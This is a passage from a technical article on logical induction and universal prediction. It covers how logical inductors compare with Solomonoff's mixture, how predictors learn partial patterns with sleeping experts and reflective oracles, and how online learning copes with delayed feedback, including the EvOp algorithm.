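where C is a constant greater than 0 that is the same for all sentences. Similarly, if the axioms do not prove φ, P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C × 2^(−K(φ)). Garrabrant and colleagues call these limits the Occam bounds.

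In this proof, trader k sets aside 2^(−K(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, which is about a tenth of a cent when K(φ) is 10. These amounts total at most $1. The trader buys up to k + 1 shares of φ at prices below 2^(−K(φ))/(k + 1). No program can compute K(φ) in general, so the trader uses the shortest program it has found so far that outputs φ. This may delay its purchases but never makes it overspend.

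The Occam bounds also apply to sentences that describe strings of bits, but they are too weak to show that P∞ dominates M. The values of 2^(−K) for strings of all lengths add up to at most 1, so their total for strings of length n shrinks towards zero as n grows. M's total for strings of length n stays above a fixed positive amount, because M includes a fair coin, which gives the strings of each length the same total weight. For some long strings, M(x) therefore exceeds the Occam bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

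### Buying strings that are cheap relative to M

To prove that P∞ does dominate M, Garrabrant and colleagues use traders that compare prices with M directly. The theorem is that

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for one constant C greater than 0 and all strings x. Trader k has $1 to spend. Each day it goes through a growing list of strings and buys up to one share of any string whose price is well below M(x)/(2(k + 1)). M(x) is uncomputable, so the trader uses estimates that rise towards it. For example, trader 9 buys only at prices below a twentieth of its estimate. If it estimates M(x) at 0.10, it pays less than half a cent.

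Suppose P∞ did not dominate M. Then for every k, shares of some string x would stay cheap enough for trader k to keep buying. We can value the trader's shares as if M generated the bits. A share of x then has an expected value of M(x) dollars, so every cent trader 9 spends buys at least 20 cents of expected value. Once it has spent 50 cents, its shares have an expected value of at least $10. If it never spends that much, it can keep buying shares of the cheap string forever, and their expected value still passes $10.

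An average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, so the shares are worth at least $10 for at least one sequence of bits. The axioms prove nothing about the bits, so a world with that sequence is plausible, and in that world trader 9 has gained at least $9. The averaging step is needed because the trader may have bought shares in mutually exclusive strings, such as 00 and 01, which cannot both pay out. In general, trader k gains at least k dollars in some plausible world. Combining the traders as before produces one that exploits the market, so P∞ must dominate M.

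### Sequences that M rules out

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that M does not dominate P∞, using a set of sequences that has positive probability under P∞ and probability 0 under M.

Number all programs and run each on the same input. Some output 0 and stop, some output 1 and stop, and the rest do something else or run forever. Call a sequence of bits separating if its ith bit is 0 whenever program i outputs 0 and 1 whenever program i outputs 1. The remaining bits can be anything.

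No algorithm can produce a separating sequence. If one could, a program could compute its own number i, use the algorithm to find the ith bit, and output the opposite, which would make the ith bit wrong.

This is not enough to show that M gives separating sequences probability 0. M(x) is also the chance that a universal machine prints x when its program consists of coin tosses, and coin tosses can do some things that no algorithm can. For example, tossing a coin forever produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1 (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014, *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*).

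Coin tosses do not help a program produce a separating sequence, because any random process with a positive chance of producing one could be turned into an algorithm that computes one. Consider the strings of length n that begin some separating sequence. The total probability M assigns to these strings can only fall as n grows. If it approached 0.10 instead of zero, it would be below 0.12 at some length, perhaps 50, and a program could store the list of those 50-bit strings.

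To find a later bit, the program would estimate M for longer strings that begin with one on the list, until it had found a total probability of 0.08. It would then choose the bit value with the larger share of this total, a share of at least 0.04. If that value were wrong, at most 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 would be left for separating sequences, but by assumption they have at least 0.10. The program would therefore get every required bit right and compute a separating sequence, which is impossible, so M's total must approach zero.

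Uniform non-dogmatism gives the opposite result for P∞. A program can run all the numbered programs in parallel, adding bᵢ to a list when program i outputs 1 and "not bᵢ" when it outputs 0. The sentences on this list are consistent, so P∞ gives a positive probability, say 0.01, to all of them being true. P∞'s total probability for the strings that begin separating sequences therefore never falls below 0.01. Once M's total for the same strings is under 0.00001, at least one of them is more than 1,000 times as probable under P∞ as under M. This factor grows without limit as M's total keeps falling, so M cannot dominate P∞. Garrabrant and colleagues call this strict domination.

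The same difference appears with arithmetic. A completion of Peano arithmetic is a consistent set of answers to every question in its language. Bienvenu and Porter show that the chance that a random process produces the first n answers of a completion falls to zero as n grows, at a rate that a program can bound. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin contrasts this with an artificial theory that no program can complete, though choosing at random between pairs of axioms completes it with 99% probability.

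One therefore cannot get good beliefs about logic just by coding sentences as bits and conditioning M on more axioms of arithmetic each day. The joint probability M gives the axioms shrinks towards zero as more are added, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may then be poorly behaved. P∞ avoids this problem because it gives the whole set of axioms a positive probability.

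### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski's earlier paper *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) looks for a prior that respects logic. It builds a theory by drawing random sentences, with shorter ones more likely, and discarding any that contradict the sentences already accepted. The process never ends, and a sentence's probability is its chance of ever entering the theory. Provable sentences have probability 1, because they never contradict a consistent theory and so eventually enter it. No program can reliably tell whether a theory is consistent, but a computer can approach the right probabilities by searching longer and longer for contradictions. The paper leaves the comparison with priors based on programs as a conjecture.

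*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a version that draws random programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, and the whole list enters the theory if it is consistent with what is already there. A later forum post proved that this version strictly dominates M. One of the programs simulates M's universal machine on coin tosses and states each resulting bit as a sentence. If that program has a 100-bit description, the prior gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that M gives it. Another program states that the bits encode a completion of arithmetic, so the prior gives the set of such sequences a positive probability, while M gives it zero.

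Dominance helps a forecaster only if the forecaster uses the observed bits in the right way. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument that this prior may fail to learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time if each observed toss simply eliminates the programs that contradict it. Programs that predict every toss lose nearly half their total weight per toss, so typically only about 3 × 10^(−27) of it remains after 100 tosses. Programs that make no prediction about the first 100 tosses keep all their weight, so they end up with most of the total even though they reflect nothing about the observed tosses.

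Bayesian conditioning avoids this problem by using the ratio P(x1)/P(x). If a program leaves the first 100 tosses unspecified, later draws must fill them in, and P(x) includes the small chance that they do so correctly, so leaving the tosses unspecified brings no advantage. Logical inductors can use the same kind of ratio. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence.

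### Limiting beliefs and daily prices

Because P∞ dominates M, it inherits M's log-loss bound up to a constant. On every string, its total log loss exceeds M's by at most ln(1/C), so its regret relative to any predictor ν in M's mixture is at most

K(ν) ln 2 + ln(1/C)

If C were one in a million, the second term would be 13.8, but the proof is by contradiction and gives no value for C.

Both P∞ and M are uncomputable, because no computable predictor can dominate all the others. LIA's price for a string x approaches P∞(x) but can rise and fall along the way, whereas M(x) can be approximated by estimates that never fall. M is universal in the sense that it dominates every predictor that a program can approximate from below in this way. P∞ is not such a predictor, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, its strict domination of M does not contradict M's universality.

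LIA can still be computable, because a program only has to calculate one day's prices at a time. For any given string, domination holds after enough days have passed, but there is no general way to calculate how many. It does not hold across all strings on any fixed day, because LIA lists prices for only finitely many sentences that day and gives all others a price of zero. Every string beyond a certain length therefore has a price of zero, and the log loss is infinite if one of them occurs.

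*Universal Inductors* reformulates logical induction as a sequence of probability distributions on infinite bit strings, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x every day. But this consistency would not give a computable forecaster the guarantee that M has. For any computable rule that forecasts the nth bit from LIA's prices on day n, the diagonal argument gives a computable sequence on which the rule's regret relative to a perfect computable predictor grows without limit, while the regret of P∞ stays bounded.

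## A regularity in part of an unpredictable sequence

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that a computable predictor could find. The sequence might begin 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A person would soon expect a 1 in every even position, and a good pooling method should soon predict it. The regret bounds do not guarantee this, because they limit the total loss over the whole sequence and not the loss on particular bits.

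Many practical problems have this form. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a program that must label each image with the character it shows. There may be no simple model of where the images come from, but a fairly simple rule connects each image to its label.

Consider how a Bayesian mixture handles the even bits. Suppose its pool includes a "pattern predictor", which gives a 1 probability 1 in even positions and ½ in odd ones. The pattern predictor's log loss is ln 2 for each pair of bits. If its starting weight is w, the mixture's total log loss after T pairs is at most T ln 2 + ln(1/w). Separating the mixture's loss on odd bits from its loss on even bits gives

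loss on even bits ≤ ln(1/w) + (T ln 2 − loss on odd bits)

The part in brackets is the mixture's advantage over coin tossing on the odd bits. If the mixture has no such advantage, its loss on the even bits never exceeds ln(1/w), so it learns the pattern. But if another predictor in the pool predicts the odd bits well, the advantage can grow without limit, and so can the mixture's loss on the even bits.

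### A misleading hypothesis that gains weight

Garrabrant gave an example of how this can happen. He adds to the pool a hypothesis, which may be uncomputable, that predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty. It gains a factor of 2 over the pattern predictor on each of these bits. It also predicts most even bits correctly, but gives 90% probability to a 0 at every fourth even bit.

Over four pairs of bits, this misleading hypothesis gives the actual sequence a probability of 0.1. The pattern predictor gives it (½)⁴, or 0.0625. The misleading hypothesis therefore gains a factor of 1.6 over its rival every eight bits, despite its error. If the two start with equal weights, the mixture makes these forecasts at the bits where the misleading hypothesis is wrong:

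| Bit | Weight of the misleading hypothesis just before | Mixture's probability for a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 0.15 |
| 16 | 96% | 0.13 |
| 24 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 32 | 98% | 0.11 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.11 |

The correct answer is 1 every time, yet the forecasts get worse. A smaller starting weight only delays the problem. Even if the misleading hypothesis starts with a millionth of its rival's weight, it overtakes the rival by bit 240. It could not mislead much more often without losing weight. If it gave 90% to a 0 at every third even bit, it would score 0.1 over three pairs, against its rival's 0.125.

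None of this violates the regret bound. The misleading hypothesis has a log loss of 2.30 per eight bits and the pattern predictor has 2.77, so the mixture should give more weight to the misleading hypothesis if all bits matter equally. But that hypothesis is a poor choice for someone who needs to predict only the even bits.

### A complaint against Bayes

The example came from an online discussion of a post that proposed using Solomonoff's mixture M for logical uncertainty. In this proposal, every sentence of arithmetic corresponds to one bit, and a program searches for proofs and gives M the value of each bit it settles. The post's author argued that M would learn any computable regularity among the bits, such as all even bits being 1, and would therefore predict many theorems long before the search reached their proofs.

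Vanessa Kosoy asked which results supported this. She knew of only the 2011 paper by Lattimore and colleagues, which covers deterministic patterns and gives no convergence rate. Its theorem also requires M to receive the bits in order. Suppose a rule makes bit 2,000 equal to bit 1,000. The theorem applies to M's forecast of bit 2,000 after it has received the previous 1,999 bits, but does not show that M gives the two bits the same probability before receiving either. The author agreed and retracted the claim.

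He then found a simple mixture that fails, which gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses; in the other, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are coin tosses. If every bit is 0, each hypothesis gains weight on the bits it predicts and loses the same amount on the others. The weights therefore keep returning to ½ each, and the mixture never gives a 0 in an even position a probability above ⅔.

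Garrabrant argued that if M does learn partial patterns, it does so because of which hypotheses are in its pool, not because of how Bayesian mixing combines them. Adding one misleading hypothesis would be enough to stop M from learning these patterns, whereas adding traders to a logical inductor's pool would not stop the inductor from learning them.

The author replied that this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general. For any prior P, there is a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones P considers less likely. Suppose P is mixed equally with a hypothesis that predicts these odd bits perfectly and treats the even bits as coin tosses. The new hypothesis's weight relative to P at least doubles after each odd bit and falls by at most half after each even bit. Just before every even bit, the new hypothesis therefore has at least twice P's weight,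 so the mixture's probability for a 1 is at most ⅔.

Garrabrant accepted the point for cases where the prior gives the actual sequence probability 0, and said that logic is such a case because no hypothesis in the pool predicts all of it correctly. The author's argument broadens the objection without answering it. It also shows that dominance is not enough for learning partial patterns. If P is M, the new mixture still dominates every predictor that M dominates, with half the constant, but it never learns the even bits. Any proof that M learns them must therefore use a property of M other than dominance.

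### What Solomonoff's mixture can learn

Lattimore and colleagues found such a proof. Their theorem concerns a computable rule that takes the bits so far as input and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, M's probability for the predicted bits approaches 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof starts with all the programs that print the history x followed by a wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, another program can run any of these and stop it at its first violation of the rule, which gives a program that prints one particular string and then halts. The total weight of such programs is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts.

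M(x) also includes the programs that print x and keep going, which don't need to specify where x ends. For example, one short program prints ones forever, so M's probability for n ones stays above a fixed positive number. But the total weight of the programs that print exactly n ones shrinks towards zero as n grows. A similar gap develops along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share of the probability also shrinks towards zero.

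The theorem requires rescaling M's forecasts so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, M can fail on a simple pattern. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, but M's probability for the repeated bit does not approach 1. Some of the probability keeps going to programs that print the history and then nothing more.

The last step of the 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it, and in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) they gave a different proof that also limits the errors. If a k-bit program can check whether a string fits the pattern, M's squared errors on the bits that the pattern determines add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 2^(2k). This bound is finite, so the errors approach zero, but it grows exponentially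 with k. For a 20-bit pattern it is about 10^17 times the constant, whereas Solomonoff's theorem gives a total of about 7 when a 20-bit program describes the source of the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth is necessary. For a rule that labels inputs and runs within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound that grows only slightly faster than k³.

The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, even when the even bits are constant. For some choice of odd bits, the total error after N bits exceeds a constant times ln N / ln ln N for infinitely many N. M's probability for the correct next even bit then approaches 1, but its probability that the whole pattern will hold does not. Suppose the errors from some point on are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. Each forecast gives the correct bit a probability of at least 99%, but the probability that the pattern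 holds for the first 9,801 of these forecasts is only 1%, and the probability that it holds forever is zero.

The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Bob divides a total probability of 1 among possible histories of odd bits. Alice divides a total probability of 1 among errors, where an error is a wrong even bit after a particular history. Both can add probability over time but never remove it, just as the estimates of M only rise. The size of an error is Alice's probability for it divided by Bob's probability for the history, and Alice wins if the sizes of the errors along some sequence add up to more than 1.

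Alice first puts ¼ on an error after the history 0 and ¼ on an error after 00. To keep their total at 1 or less, Bob must give 0 at least ½. If he gives it more, Alice puts her remaining ½ on an error after the history 1. Bob has less than ½ left for that history, so this error alone exceeds 1. If he gives 0 exactly ½, he must give all of it to 00, and Alice puts her remaining ½ on an error after 01. Bob can then raise 0 to as much as 1, but 01 can receive at most ½, so the errors add up to at least 1¼.

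Bob could have kept the total at 1 or less if he had known Alice's moves beforehand. Alice can make the total grow without limit by nesting such games. M dominates whatever a computable strategy for Alice produces, so M must also make these errors, up to a constant factor.

No program can produce the odd bits that cause this, and any computable random source produces them with probability zero. If the odd bits are ordinary coin tosses, Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to the whole sequence.

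### Experts that can abstain

The pattern predictor loses weight in the mixture because it must forecast the odd bits, about which it has no information. In a Kelly market, it would be betting on those bits against a better-informed opponent, and it would do better not to bet on them.

A specialist, also called a sleeping expert, is an expert that may abstain. According to *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026), Avrim Blum introduced the idea in 1997. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, showed in the same year how to adapt a large family of pooling methods to specialists. They had in mind tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, where there might be about 100,000 specialists, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each would forecast only when its word appeared.

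For log loss, the learner treats the awake specialists as an ordinary Bayesian mixture and leaves the weights of the sleeping ones unchanged. This is equivalent to pretending that every sleeping specialist made the same forecast as the learner. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick".

The usual regret bound follows. If specialist i starts with weight wᵢ, then

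learner's loss − specialist i's loss ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)

where both losses count only the rounds in which specialist i was awake. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* extends this to every mixable loss, with a limit of (ln N)/η for N specialists. If one of a thousand specialists always forecasts 1 in even positions and sleeps in odd ones, the learner's total loss on the even bits is at most 6.9 in log loss, or 3.5 in squared loss. The odd bits and the other experts make no difference to this limit.

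Suppose this specialist replaces the pattern predictor in Garrabrant's example. On odd bits, only the misleading hypothesis is awake, so the learner copies its forecasts and the hypothesis's weight doesn't change. At bit 8, the two still have equal weights, and the learner assigns a probability of 0.55 to a 1. The misleading hypothesis then loses most of its weight, and the learner's probability for a 1 rises to 0.92 at bit 16 and 0.99 at bit 24. The learner still predicts the odd bits perfectly, and its total log loss never exceeds ln 2.

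Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a similar counterpart of M that takes the inputs in a classification task as given and predicts only the labels. If a k-bit program computes the correct labels, the predictor's errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even without squaring. This version requires the bits it will predict to be specified in advance. It also does not give consistent probabilities for several patterns that cover overlapping sets of bits.

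Traders in LIA can abstain by not placing an order. Suppose the deductive process publishes each bit before the next day's trading. When the next bit is even-numbered and a share in "this bit is 1" costs p, a trader can buy 1 − p shares. It gains (1 − p)² once the process publishes the bit, and it never has more than 25 cents at risk. LIA limits the total of these gains, as it does for the trader that corrects inconsistent prices, so the price of these shares approaches $1.

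Another trader might make money on the odd bits and spend it pushing down the price of the even ones. The even-bit trader would profit each time, but its total profit is limited. That limit would still hold if the other trader were uncomputable and were added to LIA's pool with a budget and a small weight, because it depends only on the pool's total gain and the other traders' total losses, which the budgets still control. This supports Garrabrant's claim that a logical inductor can still learn partial patterns when other hypotheses are added.

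### Hypotheses that leave questions open

A specialist can abstain, but any forecast it makes must be complete. Some partial knowledge does not fit this format. For example, someone might know that the next number will be odd but nothing about which odd number it will be.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents such knowledge as a set of probability distributions over whole sequences. The hypothesis "all even bits are 1" is the set of all distributions in which every even bit is certain to be 1, whatever the odd bits are. These sets must be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. In another example, a noisy sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of its reports are uniformly random. The hypothesis contains every distribution that always gives each value a probability of at least 0.1.

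Kosoy proves that for any countable list of these incomplete models, some forecaster learns every true one. If the actual source belongs to a set on the list, the forecasts approach that set with probability 1. A source can belong to several sets at once. For example, if it makes every even bit 1 and gives every odd bit at least a 60% chance of being 1, the forecasts eventually reflect both facts. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the source within a set in response to the forecasts.

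The forecaster is a market much like LIA, with gamblers in place of traders. It sets its forecasts using a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and budgets again keep any single gambler from making an unlimited profit.

Each incomplete model has gamblers that bet on it. Suppose a model implies that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the market's forecast is 0.5. A gambler that pays 50 cents for a share worth $1 if the bit is 1 has an expected profit of at least 10 cents under every distribution the model allows. More generally, whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has zero expected profit under the forecast and a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. The gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before it places another, so it does not run out of money. If the forecasts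 stayed away from the probabilities a true model allows, its gambler would almost surely make an unlimited profit, which the market prevents.

Kosoy notes that when only the next bit matters, the even-bit example is a special case of sleeping experts. But the forecasts in this market cover the whole future, and after enough bits they also give a high probability to a 1 in the fifth or the fiftieth even position from now. The theorem does not bound the errors made along the way, and Kosoy does not analyse how much computing time such a forecaster would need.

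### Correcting a predictor's own forecasts

Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that M's total error on the even bits can be infinite. Dominance would keep this error finite, and so make M learn the even bits quickly, if M's pool contained a corrected copy of M. This copy would use M's rescaled forecasts for the odd bits and always forecast 1 for the even bits. It would have no advantage over M on the odd bits, so M's limited regret to it would limit M's loss on the even bits. The corrected copy must therefore lie outside the pool, because the pool contains only predictors that a program can approximate from below, and M's forecasts are not of that kind.

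*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor whose pool does contain its corrected copies. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program that tosses coins will output 1 with probability above some value p. The program may itself consult the oracle.

A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable. LIA avoids a similar contradiction because the price of a self-referential sentence can settle near 50 cents.

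The pool consists of all predictors that programs with access to a given reflective oracle can define. One member, written ξ (xi), dominates all others. A program with the same oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, unlike M's, to any accuracy. It can therefore modify ξ's forecasts in any computable way, and the resulting predictor is also in the pool.

Kusum uses this to prove a theorem about patterns that restrict the next bit's probability to an interval. For every history, a program computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The actual source may be uncomputable, but its probability for a 1 must always lie between the two. The even-bit pattern sets both limits to 1 in even positions and uses 0 and 1 in odd positions, which imposes no restriction. If d is the distance from ξ's forecast to the interval in a given round, then

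expected total of d² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × (K(l, u) + C)

K(l, u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both limits, and C is a constant that does not depend on the pattern or the source. This bound has the same form as Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but the program needs to describe only the pattern, not the whole source. If K(l, u) + C is 100, the expected total is at most 34.7, and the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the interval is at most 3,466.

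The proof compares ξ with a copy that moves each forecast to the nearest point of the interval. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ forecasts 0.5, the copy forecasts 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, the copy's expected log loss is lower by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

and a higher true probability within the interval would make the advantage larger. In general, the copy's expected advantage in each round is at least 2d². The copy belongs to the pool, so the rest of the proof is the same as for Solomonoff's theorem.

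When ξ's forecast is already inside the interval, the copy makes the same forecast, so neither has an advantage. This is the abstention trick again, with ξ as the learner. In the even-bit example, the copy has an advantage of −ln q on each even bit, where q is ξ's probability for a 1, and no advantage on the odd bits. The sum of −ln q over the even bits is therefore finite, and so is the sum of the errors 1 − q. This holds for every choice of odd bits, including those for which M's total error is infinite.

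Kusum also extends the theorem to events that involve several future bits, such as "exactly one of the next three bits is 1". For events involving m bits, the limit is roughly m times as large.

The theorem depends on an oracle that no program can fully replace. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses at the answers eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell in general when a guess has settled. The proof gives no value for C. The limits l and u must be computable, and the source must stay within them after every history that can occur.

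Lattimore and colleagues asked whether their result extends to random patterns, such as even bits that are 1 with probability 0.7 while the odd bits are arbitrary. Kusum answers this for ξ, but the question remains open for M.

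## Forecasts whose outcomes arrive after unbounded delays

The trader that learned the even bits could rely on the deductive process to publish each bit before the next day's trading. In logic, answers often take much longer to arrive. The sentence "program P outputs 0 on input n" takes almost no time to write down, but proving it may require running P for billions of steps, and the running time may grow quickly with n. If the answer to day n's question arrives on day 2ⁿ, a forecaster on day 10,000 has seen only the first 13 answers. Such delays affect all the pooling methods, because they depend on past records.

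### Limited delays

Suppose first that every outcome arrives 99 rounds late. A learner can run 100 copies of exponential weights and use them in turn, so that the first copy forecasts in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on. Each copy receives the outcome of its previous forecast before it forecasts again, so the usual regret bound applies to it. With 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, each copy forecasts 100 times and has a regret of at most 15.2. The total regret is at most 1,517, ten times the bound of 152 without delay.

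Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit this method to Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich. If a method's regret over T rounds is at most f(T) when outcomes arrive at once, a delay of D rounds raises the limit to

(D + 1) × f(T/(D + 1))

A bound that grows like √T therefore increases by a factor of √(D + 1). The constant bound for log loss increases by the full factor of D + 1, from 4.6 to 460 in this example. If the original method is the best possible, no other method can avoid the increase, because an opponent can repeat each outcome for 100 rounds, and the learner must make all 100 forecasts before seeing it.

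Joulani and colleagues extended the method to delays that vary. The learner uses any copy that isn't waiting for an outcome and creates a new one if all are waiting. The number of copies replaces D + 1 in the bound, and it is one more than the largest number of outcomes outstanding at any time. If the delays are independent draws from one distribution with a mean of 100 rounds, the expected value of that largest number is at most about 180 over 10,000 rounds, even if a single delay can be arbitrarily long.

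Delay does less harm when the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Any outcome is then as informative as any other, so the learner can use whichever ones have arrived. Delay only adds a term to the regret, proportional to the longest delay.

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, split regret into a part that does not depend on delay and a part caused by delay. Their main improvement is for problems where the learner chooses a point and sees only the loss at that point. The part caused by delay is then at most proportional to the square root of the total delay over all rounds. If 100 of 10,000 outcomes arrive 5,000 rounds late and the rest arrive at once, the bound on this part falls from about 1,710 in earlier work to 707, ignoring constant factors. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary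 Delays* (2026) splits regret in a similar way and also lets the learner guess the missing feedback, so that only the errors in its guesses add to the delay term.

None of these bounds helps when almost every outcome is still outstanding. If day n's answer arrives on day 2ⁿ, 9,986 earlier forecasts still have no answer on day 10,000. The method of separate copies then needs 9,987 copies, and its regret bound is about 15,200, although no learner can lose more than 10,000 in that time. The total delay, even counting each delay only up to round T, is about T²/2, so its square root grows in proportion to T.

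### Growing delays in mixtures and markets

In a Bayesian mixture such as Solomonoff's, growing delays make a good predictor take longer to gain influence. Consider a mixture of a fair coin and a pattern predictor that is always right but has a description 20 bits longer. Each answer that arrives doubles the pattern predictor's weight relative to the coin's, so the two weights are equal after 20 answers. If one answer arrives each day without delay, this takes 20 days. If the nth answer arrives on day 2ⁿ, it takes until day 1,048,576.

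The regret bound also fails. The mixture's total log-loss regret to the pattern predictor is at most 13.9 without delay, but reaches about half a million by day 1,048,576 with it. The regret eventually grows by about another half a million each time the number of days doubles. The forecasts still approach the right answers, but the errors shrink only about as fast as 1/n, so their sum grows without bound.

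In a Kelly market, unsettled bets tie up the bettors' money. The bettor from the earlier example, who believes 0.8 when the price is 0.5, stakes 60% of its available wealth. If it starts with $100 and makes five such bets before any pays out, it has about $1 left to stake. It then has almost no influence on the price, even though no evidence has appeared against its forecasts.

### Many forecasts of one coin

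Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, asked what a learner can still achieve when delays grow without limit. In their model, a random source produces a sequence of outcomes, and each day's observations reveal finitely many of them, possibly none. Some outcomes may never be revealed, and experts may abstain. They want to predict large computations from smaller ones, where every answer is fixed. Assuming a random source simplifies the problem by giving each forecast a correct probability, which is hard to define for a digit of π.

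Average regret need not approach zero when delays are unbounded. Suppose a learner forecasts a series of fair coins, the first once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees how each coin landed only after making all its forecasts of that coin. One expert always forecasts ½, which is the best possible forecast. A second always forecasts heads with certainty, and a third always forecasts tails with certainty.

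After five coins there have been 11,111 rounds. Any learner has an expected squared loss of at least ¼ in each round, so its expected total loss is at least 2,778. Whichever side the fifth coin lands on, the expert that always forecasts that side was right in the last 10,000 rounds and has a total loss of at most 1,111. The learner's expected regret to the better expert is therefore at least 1,667, or 15% of the number of rounds. The same calculation applies after every later coin, so no learner's average regret approaches zero.

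Regret is therefore a poor guide to which expert to trust. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights with η = ½ and the fifth coin lands heads. The heads expert then has at least e^833 times the weight of the ½ expert, and the learner forecasts heads with near certainty in all 100,000 rounds of the sixth coin. Its expected loss on that coin is about 50,000, while the ½ expert's loss is 25,000.

Giving later rounds less weight can remove the gamblers' advantage in this example, but the same weights can fail in others. Multiplying the loss in round n by 1/n makes each coin here count about equally. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that if the learner instead forecasts the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, each coin counts about ten times as much as the one before under the same weights. A different weighting might solve that case, but choosing it would require knowing in advance how the outcomes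 repeat.

The same difficulty can arise without randomness. An earlier forum post, *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback*, describes a sequence built from bits that each take exponential time to compute and that no faster program can predict better than chance. The sequence repeats each bit over a longer block than the last, and the ideal forecast is again ½. Another post, *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*, conjectured that every algorithm that sees the bits slowly must fail in some environment. According to *another concise open problem*, Janos Kramer disproved the conjecture its author had posted previously.

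### Scoring experts on sparse rounds

The gamblers gain their advantage by making thousands of forecasts that are all right or all wrong together. EvOp, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, counts only one of these forecasts. To compare two experts, it finds a round in which their forecasts differ by more than some threshold 1/m, waits until the outcome of that round arrives, and only then looks for another such round. With squared loss, expert i's score against expert j is

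Σ (loss of i − loss of j − ε/m²)

where the sum covers only these test rounds and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A low score is good. The term ε/m² slightly favours expert i, so a challenger that has merely been lucky needs more and more luck to stay ahead.

In the coin example, each coin provides one test. The heads expert's and the ½ expert's forecasts differ by ½, so a threshold of ⅓ detects the difference. With ε = ½, the heads expert's score against the ½ expert falls by 0.31 when a coin lands heads and rises by 0.69 when it lands tails. On average it rises by 0.19 per coin, so with probability 1 it grows without limit. The ½ expert's score against the heads expert falls by 0.31 per coin on average.

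EvOp compares every expert with every other at every threshold. Expert i's overall score is the largest value, over all j and m, of

i − j − m + (score of i against j at threshold 1/m)

and EvOp copies the expert with the lowest overall score among those that make a forecast that day. The term i penalises experts far down the list, while −j and −m make it harder for later challengers and finer thresholds to raise an expert's score. These terms also mean that EvOp needs to check only finitely many comparisons each day.

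Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor call an expert Bayes-optimal if each of its forecasts minimises the expected loss given the observations so far, and the outcomes it forecasts all eventually arrive. They prove that if the pool contains an expert that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence of rounds, EvOp's forecasts on that subsequence approach the expert's with probability 1. The chance that a challenger ever beats the optimal expert by a given margin falls exponentially as the margin grows, so the optimal expert's overall score stays below some limit. Only finitely many experts can have scores that stay below that limit forever. Any of these that kept disagreeing with the optimal expert would keep losing tests until its own score rose past the limit.

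Different experts can be optimal on different subsequences. For example, a sequence might alternate between questions about distant digits of π and questions that no expert in the pool predicts well. In the random version of this problem, EvOp learns the right probabilities for the first kind of question regardless of what happens with the second.

The guarantee requires an exactly optimal expert. If the pool contains only good but imperfect experts, EvOp is not guaranteed to follow the best of them. EvOp also has no mechanism for making related forecasts consistent, for example by giving a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

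### How long EvOp takes

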